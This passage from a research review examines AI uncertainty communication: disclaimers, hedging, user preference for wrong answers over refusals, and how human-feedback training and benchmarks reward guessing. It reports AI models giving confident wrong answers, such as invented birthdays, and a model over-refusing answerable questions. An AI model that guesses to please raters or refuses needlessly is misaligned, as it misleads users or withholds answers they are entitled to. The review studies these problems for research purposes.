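People rated answers with inaccurate explanations as slightly less useful. They rated wrong confidence scores lower than accurate ones, but rated irrelevant notes about limitations much the same as relevant ones. In their comments, nobody mentioned that a source failed to support its answer, and some praised inaccurate explanations for encouraging them to think critically. So an assistant could warn about the wrong weakness without users noticing.

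People rated answers with no explanation the most useful, whether the answers were sound or flawed. The explanations may have made people more critical, or just given them more to read. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the limitation notes, because the explanations given with an answer were either all accurate or all inaccurate. It also measured only ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have rejected more of the flawed answers.

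### The decline of "I am not a doctor"

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 models to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. Questions about medication safety had the lowest rate, at 2.5 percent across all models.

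The 2022 starting figure is uncertain because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper also reports that the share of answers about medical images with disclaimers fell to 1.05 percent, but this doesn't match its results for individual models. The four models from 2025 average about 10 percent, because Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in 69 percent of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26 percent of those about mammograms and skin.

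A larger study from November 2026, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues), found disclaimers in 11 percent of 35,055 answers from 41 models on 19 mental-health cases. This probably doesn't mean disclaimers have become more common again, since the questions were different and a few models raised the average. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91 percent of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did, and Claude Fable 5 did so in at most 2 percent, whoever was asking. Across all models, the rate was 14 percent when the user wrote as a patient or caregiver and 6 percent when writing as a clinician.

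Disclaimer rates also depend heavily on the task and on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2024 versions of GPT-4o included disclaimers in at most 12 percent of answers about mammograms. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found them in 97 percent of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, 83 percent of answers to written questions had a disclaimer, compared with 28 percent of answers about images.

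Advice to see a professional has remained common. Using an automated classifier, Flathers and colleagues found it in 85 percent of answers. In a sample that human coders also checked, the classifier found it in 85 percent of answers and the coders in 74 percent. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found it in 97 percent of answers from four models to 227 real patient questions. Raters had judged that a third of those patients could care for themselves or wait.

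Advice that appears in nearly every answer works much like a standing notice. The models made the advice more urgent for more serious symptoms, which helps a patient decide how soon to see a doctor, but it doesn't indicate whether the rest of the answer is right.

### Keeping notices or dropping them

Companies have a commercial reason to remove disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, says that without disclaimers people worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more. He wants companies to keep the disclaimers because, as MIT News reports, he thinks they interrupt automatic trust and prompt people to read more critically.

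According to *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, companies may also need disclaimers for legal protection, but it is doubtful that inconsistent ones improve users' trust or health. A notice can protect the company even if nobody reads it, so its presence is no evidence that it helps users. Honesty is a better reason to keep one, because the assistant does make mistakes and a new user may not know that.

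The main argument against notices is habituation, the tendency to stop noticing a repeated warning. If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time and puts a notice on every answer, 19 out of 20 notices accompany a right answer. Bickmore and colleagues, drawing on research into spoken warnings, write that frequent warnings annoy people, who then ignore them, especially if they are false alarms. Bo and colleagues expect notices to work best for new or occasional users for the same reason. However, none of these experiments followed people long enough to measure habituation to a chatbot's notice.

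A notice that people did heed could also lead them to reject many right answers. Suppose it lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by 20 percentage points. Over 1,000 answers from the same assistant, users would catch 10 more errors but reject 190 more right answers. They would keep most of those right answers if the notice led them to check answers instead of rejecting them, so a reminder to verify is better than a bare statement that the assistant can be wrong.

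## What does hedging cost when the question is simple?

Hedging the right answer to a simple question probably adds little reading time. It probably has a somewhat larger effect on how competent the assistant seems and how readily people accept the answer. This is an inference from research on conversation, human advisers, and AI systems doing harder tasks, because no experiment appears to have varied hedging and question difficulty together. In that research, people rated advisers lower for saying "I am not sure", but mostly not for giving a probability.

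### One needless hedge

Someone asks an assistant for the boiling point of water at sea level, and it replies, "100 °C, but I may be mistaken." The answer is right, so the hedge signals a possible error where there is none.

Reading the extra words takes a second or two, and the hedge takes more time if it sends the user off to check. It may also make the assistant look less competent, since most people expect a reference source to have the answer to a simple question. A user who doesn't remember the answer may doubt it and leave it out of her homework. And if the assistant adds the same words to every answer, she can't use them to tell when it is actually unsure.

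Hedging on a simple question does different harm depending on what the user already knows. A chemistry teacher who asks the question as a test won't doubt the 100 °C, but may think less of the assistant. A ten-year-old may trust the figure less without finding the hedge odd. Users like the child can end up rejecting a correct answer, because a question that is simple for the model may not be simple for them.

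### Why readers look for a reason

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative. In his account, listeners expect speakers to follow four maxims: give as much information as is needed and no more (quantity), say only what you have grounds for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an interpretation that makes sense of it.

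The assistant could have given the boiling point as just "100 °C", so a reader who takes it to be a cooperative speaker assumes it had a reason to add a hedge. The obvious reason is doubt about this figure, so the reader concludes that the figure is doubtful. That conclusion is false, even though the hedge is literally true because any assistant may be mistaken.

Experiments show that people infer extra meaning from unnecessary remarks. In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) gave readers short stories such as "John went grocery shopping. He paid the cashier!" Readers already assume that shoppers pay, so they made sense of the second sentence by concluding that John doesn't usually pay.

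They were far less likely to conclude this when the sentence had no exclamation mark or introductory phrase to show that the speaker meant to draw attention to it. By analogy, "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer should raise more doubt than the same caveat in small print. But Kravtchenko and Demberg did not study hedges or AI, and they cite evidence that listeners often tolerate unnecessary detail.

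Grice's reasoning also fails if the reader doesn't think the assistant is choosing its words for her. Some of Kim's participants thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability. A reader who takes "I may be mistaken" for legal boilerplate won't doubt the 100 °C answer, but she also has no reason to heed the hedge when an answer is wrong.

An informative qualification avoids both problems. If an assistant says that water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 95 °C at 1,500 metres, the reader learns when the first figure would be wrong and can see why the assistant mentioned altitude.

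### Do people prefer confident advisers?

Psychologists have studied the drawbacks of sounding unsure for longer in people than in machines. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave estimates that were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

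According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number, yet two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Students also thought this adviser knew more. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a shortcut in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

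The preference for confident advisers can reverse when people see one make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the designs in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The witness was either certain or uncertain, and either did or did not make an error about when a thief left a room. The students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, and the uncertain witness more credible when there was one.

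In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that both patterns arise because people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they have evidence about how well the two match. In Tenney, Meikle and colleagues' *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), people who had put their overconfidence into words lost standing once their poor performance came out, while those who had shown it only through their manner mostly did not. A text chatbot conveys confidence through words rather than posture or tone of voice, so saying "definitely"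 in a wrong answer should hurt its standing once users discover the error.

### Advisers who are right but unsure

Hedging on the boiling point is like being an adviser who is right but sounds unsure, a case included in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013). Participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. "Sure" advisers stated about 95 percent confidence and "unsure" ones about 30 percent. Each adviser was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. The table shows the advisers' average credibility ratings when participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right.

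| Adviser | First study (184 people) | Second study (120 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right but unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and sure | 2.23 | 2.39 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |

When people could see who was right, they penalised needless doubt less than unjustified confidence. The accurate adviser lost 0.33 points for needless doubt in the first study and a statistically insignificant 0.14 in the second, while the inaccurate adviser lost about 0.6 points for unjustified confidence in both. Confidence did not significantly affect how far people moved their estimates towards the advice.

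Another 131 people in the second study never learned whether the adviser was right. They rated sure advisers at 3.54 and unsure ones at 3.20, regardless of the advisers' accuracy. The advisers' confidence had a larger effect on their behaviour. They moved their estimates 93 percent of the way to a sure adviser's figure, but only 60 percent of the way to an unsure one's. The ten-year-old is like these people, who got no feedback, while the teacher who knows the boiling point is more like the participants who did.

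A third group could keep their lottery tickets for a prize draw or spend them on feedback. On average, they bought feedback 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unsure and 0.63 times when the adviser was sure. A hedge should prompt extra checking when an answer is doubtful, but checking a simple answer is mostly wasted effort. An ordinary hedge would probably have smaller effects, because "I may be mistaken" expresses much less doubt than a stated confidence of 30 percent.

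### Uncertain advice or an unsure adviser?

An adviser can be sure of herself and still give uncertain advice. "There is a 57 percent chance that the Cubs will win" expresses uncertainty about the game, while "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" also casts doubt on the speaker's competence. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested these two kinds of uncertainty separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom predicted the results of that day's baseball or basketball games.

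People rated advisers who said "I am not sure" lower than confident ones, but they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of scores or a numerical probability, or who said one team was "more likely" to win. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's summary, reports that people rated "There is a 57% chance" higher than a flat prediction, "I am X% confident" about the same, and "Probably" lower. Participants followed uncertain advice as often as certain advice. When they had to choose, more than four in five picked an adviser who gave approximate probabilities over one who made flat predictions.

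This suggests that developers should replace "I'm not sure" with a probability, but the advice may not suit simple facts. People know that a baseball game could go either way, so a flat prediction sounds overconfident and "57 percent" sounds better informed. The boiling point of water is settled, so most readers would find "There is a 99 percent chance that it is 100 °C" strange. Rude (2023) suggests that the conflicting findings on confident advisers may depend on what kind of uncertainty people think they face.

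*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* supports the same conclusion. Its abstract reports that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though cues about how certain the situation is can change this. When advisers made several predictions, people also took variation in their confidence as a sign of expertise. Some advisers seemed more expert when they lowered their average confidence, provided they varied it more. An assistant that hedges the boiling point and a disputed drug interaction in the same words shows no such variation. If it stated the boiling point plainly, its hedge on the drug interaction might make it look more expert.

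### Needless doubt from an AI

Two experiments tested what happens when an AI understates its confidence, although neither used simple questions. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its stated confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

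| AI's average stated confidence | Adopted its advice (%) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5 | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0 | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6 | 7.2 |

Understating the AI's confidence by 10 points nearly halved the benefit people got from it. They also rejected its correct advice significantly more often. Only 29 percent of those who saw the low scores realised they were too low, and trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, so a satisfaction survey could have missed the problem.

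In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was underconfident, accurate or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. This time, 76 percent of the group with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. But they adopted its advice no more often than in the first experiment, so knowing about the underconfidence evidently didn't lead them to correct for it. Their trust in the AI's predictions was also lower, at 4.42 compared with 4.99.

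Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how an AI's needless doubt affects the way people judge its later answers. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. For one group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 correctly but with only 10 to 40 percent confidence. On the last 45 questions, its confidence scores were as informative as those a control group saw throughout.

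After those five needless doubts, people gained about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. A third group saw five confident errors instead and gained 4.0 cents. Confident errors reduced bets more, but the two kinds of mistake cost people nearly the same amount of money. This is the best evidence that false alarms can make later warnings less useful, but the study used numerical scores and immediate feedback. People who ask a chatbot a simple question rarely find out right away whether the answer was correct.

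Verbal hedges make an AI sound less confident. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the AI's apparent confidence averaged 85.7 out of 100 when people saw descriptions without hedges and 56.6 when they also saw hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. The average rating of how likely the moves were to be right fell less, from 67.3 to 61.5. But most of the moves were wrong, so some loss of credibility was justified.

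It is less clear whether an AI that sounds less confident also seems less competent. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which hedged language lowered trust, but their own experiment found no significant effect of tone on trust. Kim's participants became less willing to depend on the system after first-person hedges, but rated its competence about the same. Both experiments used hard or debatable questions, on which people may excuse some doubt. People might be less forgiving of doubt on simple questions, such as the boiling point of water.

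### When 99 answers in 100 are right

Routine hedging on simple questions fails the net-gain condition from the section on false alarms by a wide margin. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 simple questions, gets 990 right, and puts a first-person hedge on every answer. If users respond as Kim's participants did, they will catch about one more error and reject about 37 more right answers. To break even, the assistant would have to hedge wrong answers about 44 times as often as right ones. If it hedged five of its ten errors, it could hedge only about 11 of the 990 right answers.

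This calculation probably overstates the harm for facts that users half remember. Unlike Kim's participants, many people who see "100 °C" will recognise it and ignore the hedge. The calculation fits better when a question is easy for the model but not for the user, such as the paracetamol limit. Counting a wrong dose nine times as heavily, as before, lowers the required ratio from 44 to about 5, but hedging every answer still falls far short of that.

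### An unhedged mistake on an easy question

Developers may still hedge simple answers because they fear that a confident error on an easy question will cause users to lose trust. If an assistant states flatly that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, a user who notices may wonder what else it gets wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones.

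The 577 participants, all U.S. adults, first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of three to seven connected boxes. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams for half the participants and the most complex for the other half. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, so the bids measure how much they expect from the tool.

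Anthis and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Supported: average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Easy-task errors reduce use more than hard-task errors | Not supported: 23 cents against 25 (p = 0.16) |
| This difference grows when there are several errors | Not supported |
| Easy-task errors do at least as much damage as two extra hard-task errors | Supported for three easy against five hard, but not for one easy against three hard |

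The partial support for the last hypothesis means little, because the test allowed a margin of five cents and two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. Three easy errors could therefore count as "at least as bad" as five hard ones even if difficulty made no difference.

Participants' expectations of AI's usefulness, measured by questionnaire, fell slightly more after errors on easy tasks than on harder ones (p = 0.036). Earlier studies that Anthis and colleagues cite had also found that people judge a system less accurate when it fails on something easy. In this experiment, that judgment hardly affected what people would pay, except among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors on easy tasks, they bid about nine cents less than the other participants. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it would make sense if people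 who know little about AI expect it to find the same things easy as a person does.

The number of errors also mattered in the betting game, where a single confident error had no significant effect on later bets but five lowered them by 1.4 cents. A rare error on an easy question may therefore do less lasting damage to an assistant's reputation than developers fear, which weakens the case for hedging every simple answer to protect it. But neither experiment measured the harm to a user who believes a wrong answer. Participants in both learned which outputs were wrong, while a user who reads "90 °C" and doesn't know better may never find out.

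## Do users prefer a wrong answer to no answer, and how does that shape the models?

In a 2026 experiment, people were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than right ones. Nobody had told them which answers were wrong, so this doesn't show that people want false answers. But developers use people's ratings to train their models, and a model trained on ratings like these would always guess. Most of the standard tests that researchers checked in 2025 also gave no credit for "I don't know". In its published rules from the same year, OpenAI ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, the reverse of the users' ratings.

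### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals side by side

Nahar and colleagues, whose rating scales appear in the first section, recruited 599 US adults in February 2026. Nearly three-quarters of them used AI tools at least a few times a week. The researchers chose 36 questions on subjects such as health, law and geography, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write correct and incorrect answers. Each participant saw 18 questions, with one reply to each.

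One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. Two groups saw eight right answers, eight wrong ones and two knowledge refusals, and another two saw seven right answers, seven wrong ones and four knowledge refusals. In one group of each pair, the refusals came with a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

| Average satisfaction (1–5) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
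|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were significantly more satisfied with right answers than with wrong ones, and significantly more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. On accuracy, they rated right answers about 3.9 out of 5 and wrong answers about 3.1.

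Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the gain was only 0.18 points and could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that a reason can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. Repetition may also have made the reasons less effective, because people who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice. Even the best-liked refusals scored more than a point below wrong answers.

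Averaged over all 18 replies, satisfaction was 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Based on the figures in the table, four unexplained refusals would lower average satisfaction to about 2.9. Yet people's overall rating of the system did not differ significantly between the groups. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 0.10 lower to 0.28 higher. An earlier study that Nahar and colleagues cite similarly found that people considered systems that withheld uncertain predictions as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave a prediction.

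### Did people want the wrong answers?

An accuracy rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so most participants probably thought a wrong answer might be right, and it is reasonable to prefer that to no answer. The wording of the question also put refusals at a disadvantage, because participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer" and those who had received no answer had little reason to give more than the lowest score. No participant had to choose between a wrong answer and a refusal.

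People can judge wrong answers much more harshly when they learn the truth. In the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues, people who got feedback rated confident but wrong advisers least credible. Wrong answers can also do harm, as the experiments on film details by Marcoccia and colleagues showed.

Nahar's participants also seemed to favour refusals in principle. At the end, they rated the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information 4.12 out of 5 on average, but rated the statement that they would rather get some answer than none only 3.03. The paper marks the first statement as reverse-scored. This reading assumes that 4.12 is the average before reversal; if it is the average after reversal, most participants rejected the statement. So people may agree that an AI should admit ignorance and still give low ratings to the replies in which it does.

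People who saw the AI occasionally refuse to answer rated its other answers as no more accurate, and thought it no more confident in them, than people who saw no refusals did. Refusals could have made the other answers more believable by suggesting that the AI answered only when it had good grounds. But people in this experiment had no reason to believe those answers more, because the researchers had assigned refusals to questions regardless of difficulty, and half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would come to trust an assistant whose refusals did replace its errors.

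### People who want definite answers

Nahar and colleagues also measured *need for cognitive closure*, the wish for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The researchers expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with refusals, but the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was about 1.9 points whatever a person's score.

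People one standard deviation above the average in need for closure gave the system that never refused an overall rating 0.41 points higher than the systems that did (p = 0.003). For people with average or low scores, the difference was not significant. Those with a high need for closure were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the right answers 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. An assistant that never refused would therefore appeal most to people who are less likely to notice its errors.

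Participants read prepared replies to general-knowledge questions they had not asked. They could not rephrase a question after a refusal, and they lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. Half of the answers were wrong, far more than most people would see in daily use. Someone who had acted on a wrong answer about tax or medicine might rank it below a refusal.

### Refusals that give a reason or offer something else

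In research that Nahar and colleagues summarise, Pasch found that users strongly penalised refusals made on ethical grounds compared with ordinary replies. But people may dislike these refusals for reasons that don't apply to "I don't know". They may think the assistant is withholding the answer, or they may feel judged. When an assistant lacks the knowledge, its only alternative to saying so is to guess. We therefore can't infer from Pasch's result how much users dislike "I don't know".

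Other researchers have compared ways of refusing. Wester and colleagues found that brief refusals frustrated people more, and seemed less useful, than more informative ones. According to *Hide or Highlight*, an experiment by Do and Geyer (2025), the styles Wester's team tested included giving a reason, stressing that the request was inappropriate, and offering to discuss something related. People were less frustrated and more satisfied with the offer than with a plain refusal. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred explained refusals to direct ones, but preferred full compliance to both.

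These results fit Nahar's experiment, in which giving a reason helped. They suggest that users object partly to being left with nothing to do next. An assistant that can't confirm a paracetamol dose could tell the user that the limit is on the packet and that a pharmacist can check it. That would still be a knowledge refusal, but a more useful one than "I'm unable to answer that question".

### Leaving out only the doubtful part

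An assistant can also withhold only the part of an answer that it doubts. Do and Geyer tested this with 148 fellow IBM employees. Each participant read four short biographies ChatGPT had written of little-known people. On average, 43 percent of the facts in a biography were wrong.

The researchers treated the wrong facts differently in each of five groups. In the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", for example, the move to Paris is in doubt. One group saw the sentence unchanged, one saw the doubtful words highlighted, and one saw the reliable words highlighted. A fourth group read "He studied architecture [..]", and a fifth read that he had moved "to another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

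| Version of the answer | Judged the statement correctly (%) | Trust (1–5) | Rated correctness (1–5) | Rated completeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66 | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78 | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 |

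People judged significantly more statements correctly when the doubtful parts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted, but the improvement over the unchanged text was not significant. Trust and rated correctness were significantly higher with both methods than in the other three groups. Removing text did not significantly lower rated completeness, although with about 30 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real drop.

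The higher trust was deserved, because the edited biographies contained no known errors. Do and Geyer used human fact-checkers' labels to decide what to remove, so their edits were as well targeted as the perfect hedges in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. A real assistant would leave in some errors and delete some correct facts. The judging task also favoured removal, because a false statement was easier to reject when the biography no longer contained the same claim.

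Vague wording also hides the doubt. A reader who sees "another country" can't tell that the system left out "Paris", whereas "[..]" shows that something is missing, so only "[..]" counts as a limit statement. Neither method helps when the doubtful part is what the user wants to know. If an assistant removes the figure from an answer about the maximum dose of paracetamol, it has in effect refused to answer, and replacing the figure with "a few grams" could be dangerous.

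### How ratings can teach a model to guess

Developers often train assistants with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline, it has three steps:

1. People compare or rate several replies to the same request.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which replies people will prefer.
3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that it produces replies the reward model scores highly.

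If people rate guesses above refusals, the reward model learns to do the same, and the assistant learns to guess. Nahar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The AI could reply "State College", which is wrong, or say it isn't confident enough to answer. A rater may suspect the first reply is wrong and still prefer it because it is concrete.

The satisfaction scores from their experiment show how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a developer used them directly as rewards. A right answer earns 3.75, a wrong one 2.98, and an unexplained refusal 1.23. If p is the chance that a guess is right, the expected reward for guessing is

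3.75p + 2.98(1 − p) = 2.98 + 0.77p.

This is above 1.23 even when p is zero, so the assistant would do best by never refusing, however unlikely its guess is to be right. Explaining the refusal would not change this, because an explained refusal earned at most 1.91.

Nahar and colleagues did not train a model, and real training differs from this example. Paid raters may be told to reward honesty, or may have time to check facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback has reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The pressure to guess should be greatest where raters can't easily tell that an answer is wrong.

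It is less clear whether this training also favours confident wording over hedged wording. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that the training rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that raters prefer replies that agree with them, but a reply can agree or disagree with the rater whether it is hedged or confident, so this evidence doesn't settle whether training favours confident wording.

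Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident. But right answers seemed more confident than wrong ones, by 9.5 points out of 100, so accuracy may explain some of the link. A better test would show raters the same answer with and without a hedge. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues came close to this. First-person hedges made people less willing to depend on the system but hardly changed how competent they rated it.

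### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They compare this to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

The comparison fits nine of the ten widely used tests they examined, because those nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, the model could still grade an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

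As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is again the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies this to a question on which the model has a 40 percent chance of being right.

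| Scoring | Right | Wrong | No answer | Expected score for guessing | Better to decline when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in Nahar's experiment | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.29 | never |
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | never |
| Target of 50% | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | 50% |
| Target of 75% | 1 | −3 | 0 | −1.4 | 75% |
| Target of 90% | 1 | −9 | 0 | −5.0 | 90% |

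(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent target, but its formula gives 3, as does the later version in *Nature*.)

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. The satisfaction scores penalise declining even more, because a refusal is rated lower than a wrong answer.

Scoring tests by accuracy alone affects the choice of models even if developers never train on the tests, because they use the scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which model is better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but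 o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

Better training data would not remove the problem. The same paper proves, for a simplified setting, that after its first stage of training a model will invent answers at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to decline instead. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, OpenAI also says that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

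### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how the choice of score affects a simple safeguard against errors. A model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and declines otherwise. The table shows the results on SimpleQA with and without the safeguard. The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns.

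| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for all four models. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Accuracy still fell for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. Subtracting a point for each error would lead the developer to adopt it for all four.

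The researchers also added the scoring rule to the questions, including the credit for declining. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was larger, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake is therefore of limited help if the model overestimates its chances of being right.

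The experiment compared scores for existing models but did not train any with the new scoring, so it can't show how much less models would guess if the standard tests changed. The scoring also has only three categories, right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and gives no separate credit for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1950". A developer who optimised for it might get more refusals but no better hedges. Too large a penalty can also make a model decline questions it could answer. In one test that Nahar and colleagues describe, the Llama model with the fewest invented answers refused 57 percent of the questions that had an answer.

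Gemini 4 Carbon readily declines to answer, so developers can evidently resist the pressure to guess. But this does not solve the problem of user satisfaction. If users react as people did in Nahar's experiment, they will like many of those refusals less than they would have liked wrong answers.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked possible replies from best to worst:

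1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues report the same order from the December 2025 version, but without hedged answers: right answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers. Nahar's participants also put right answers first, but they ranked wrong answers above refusals. A company that trained only on user satisfaction would therefore be training against its own rules.

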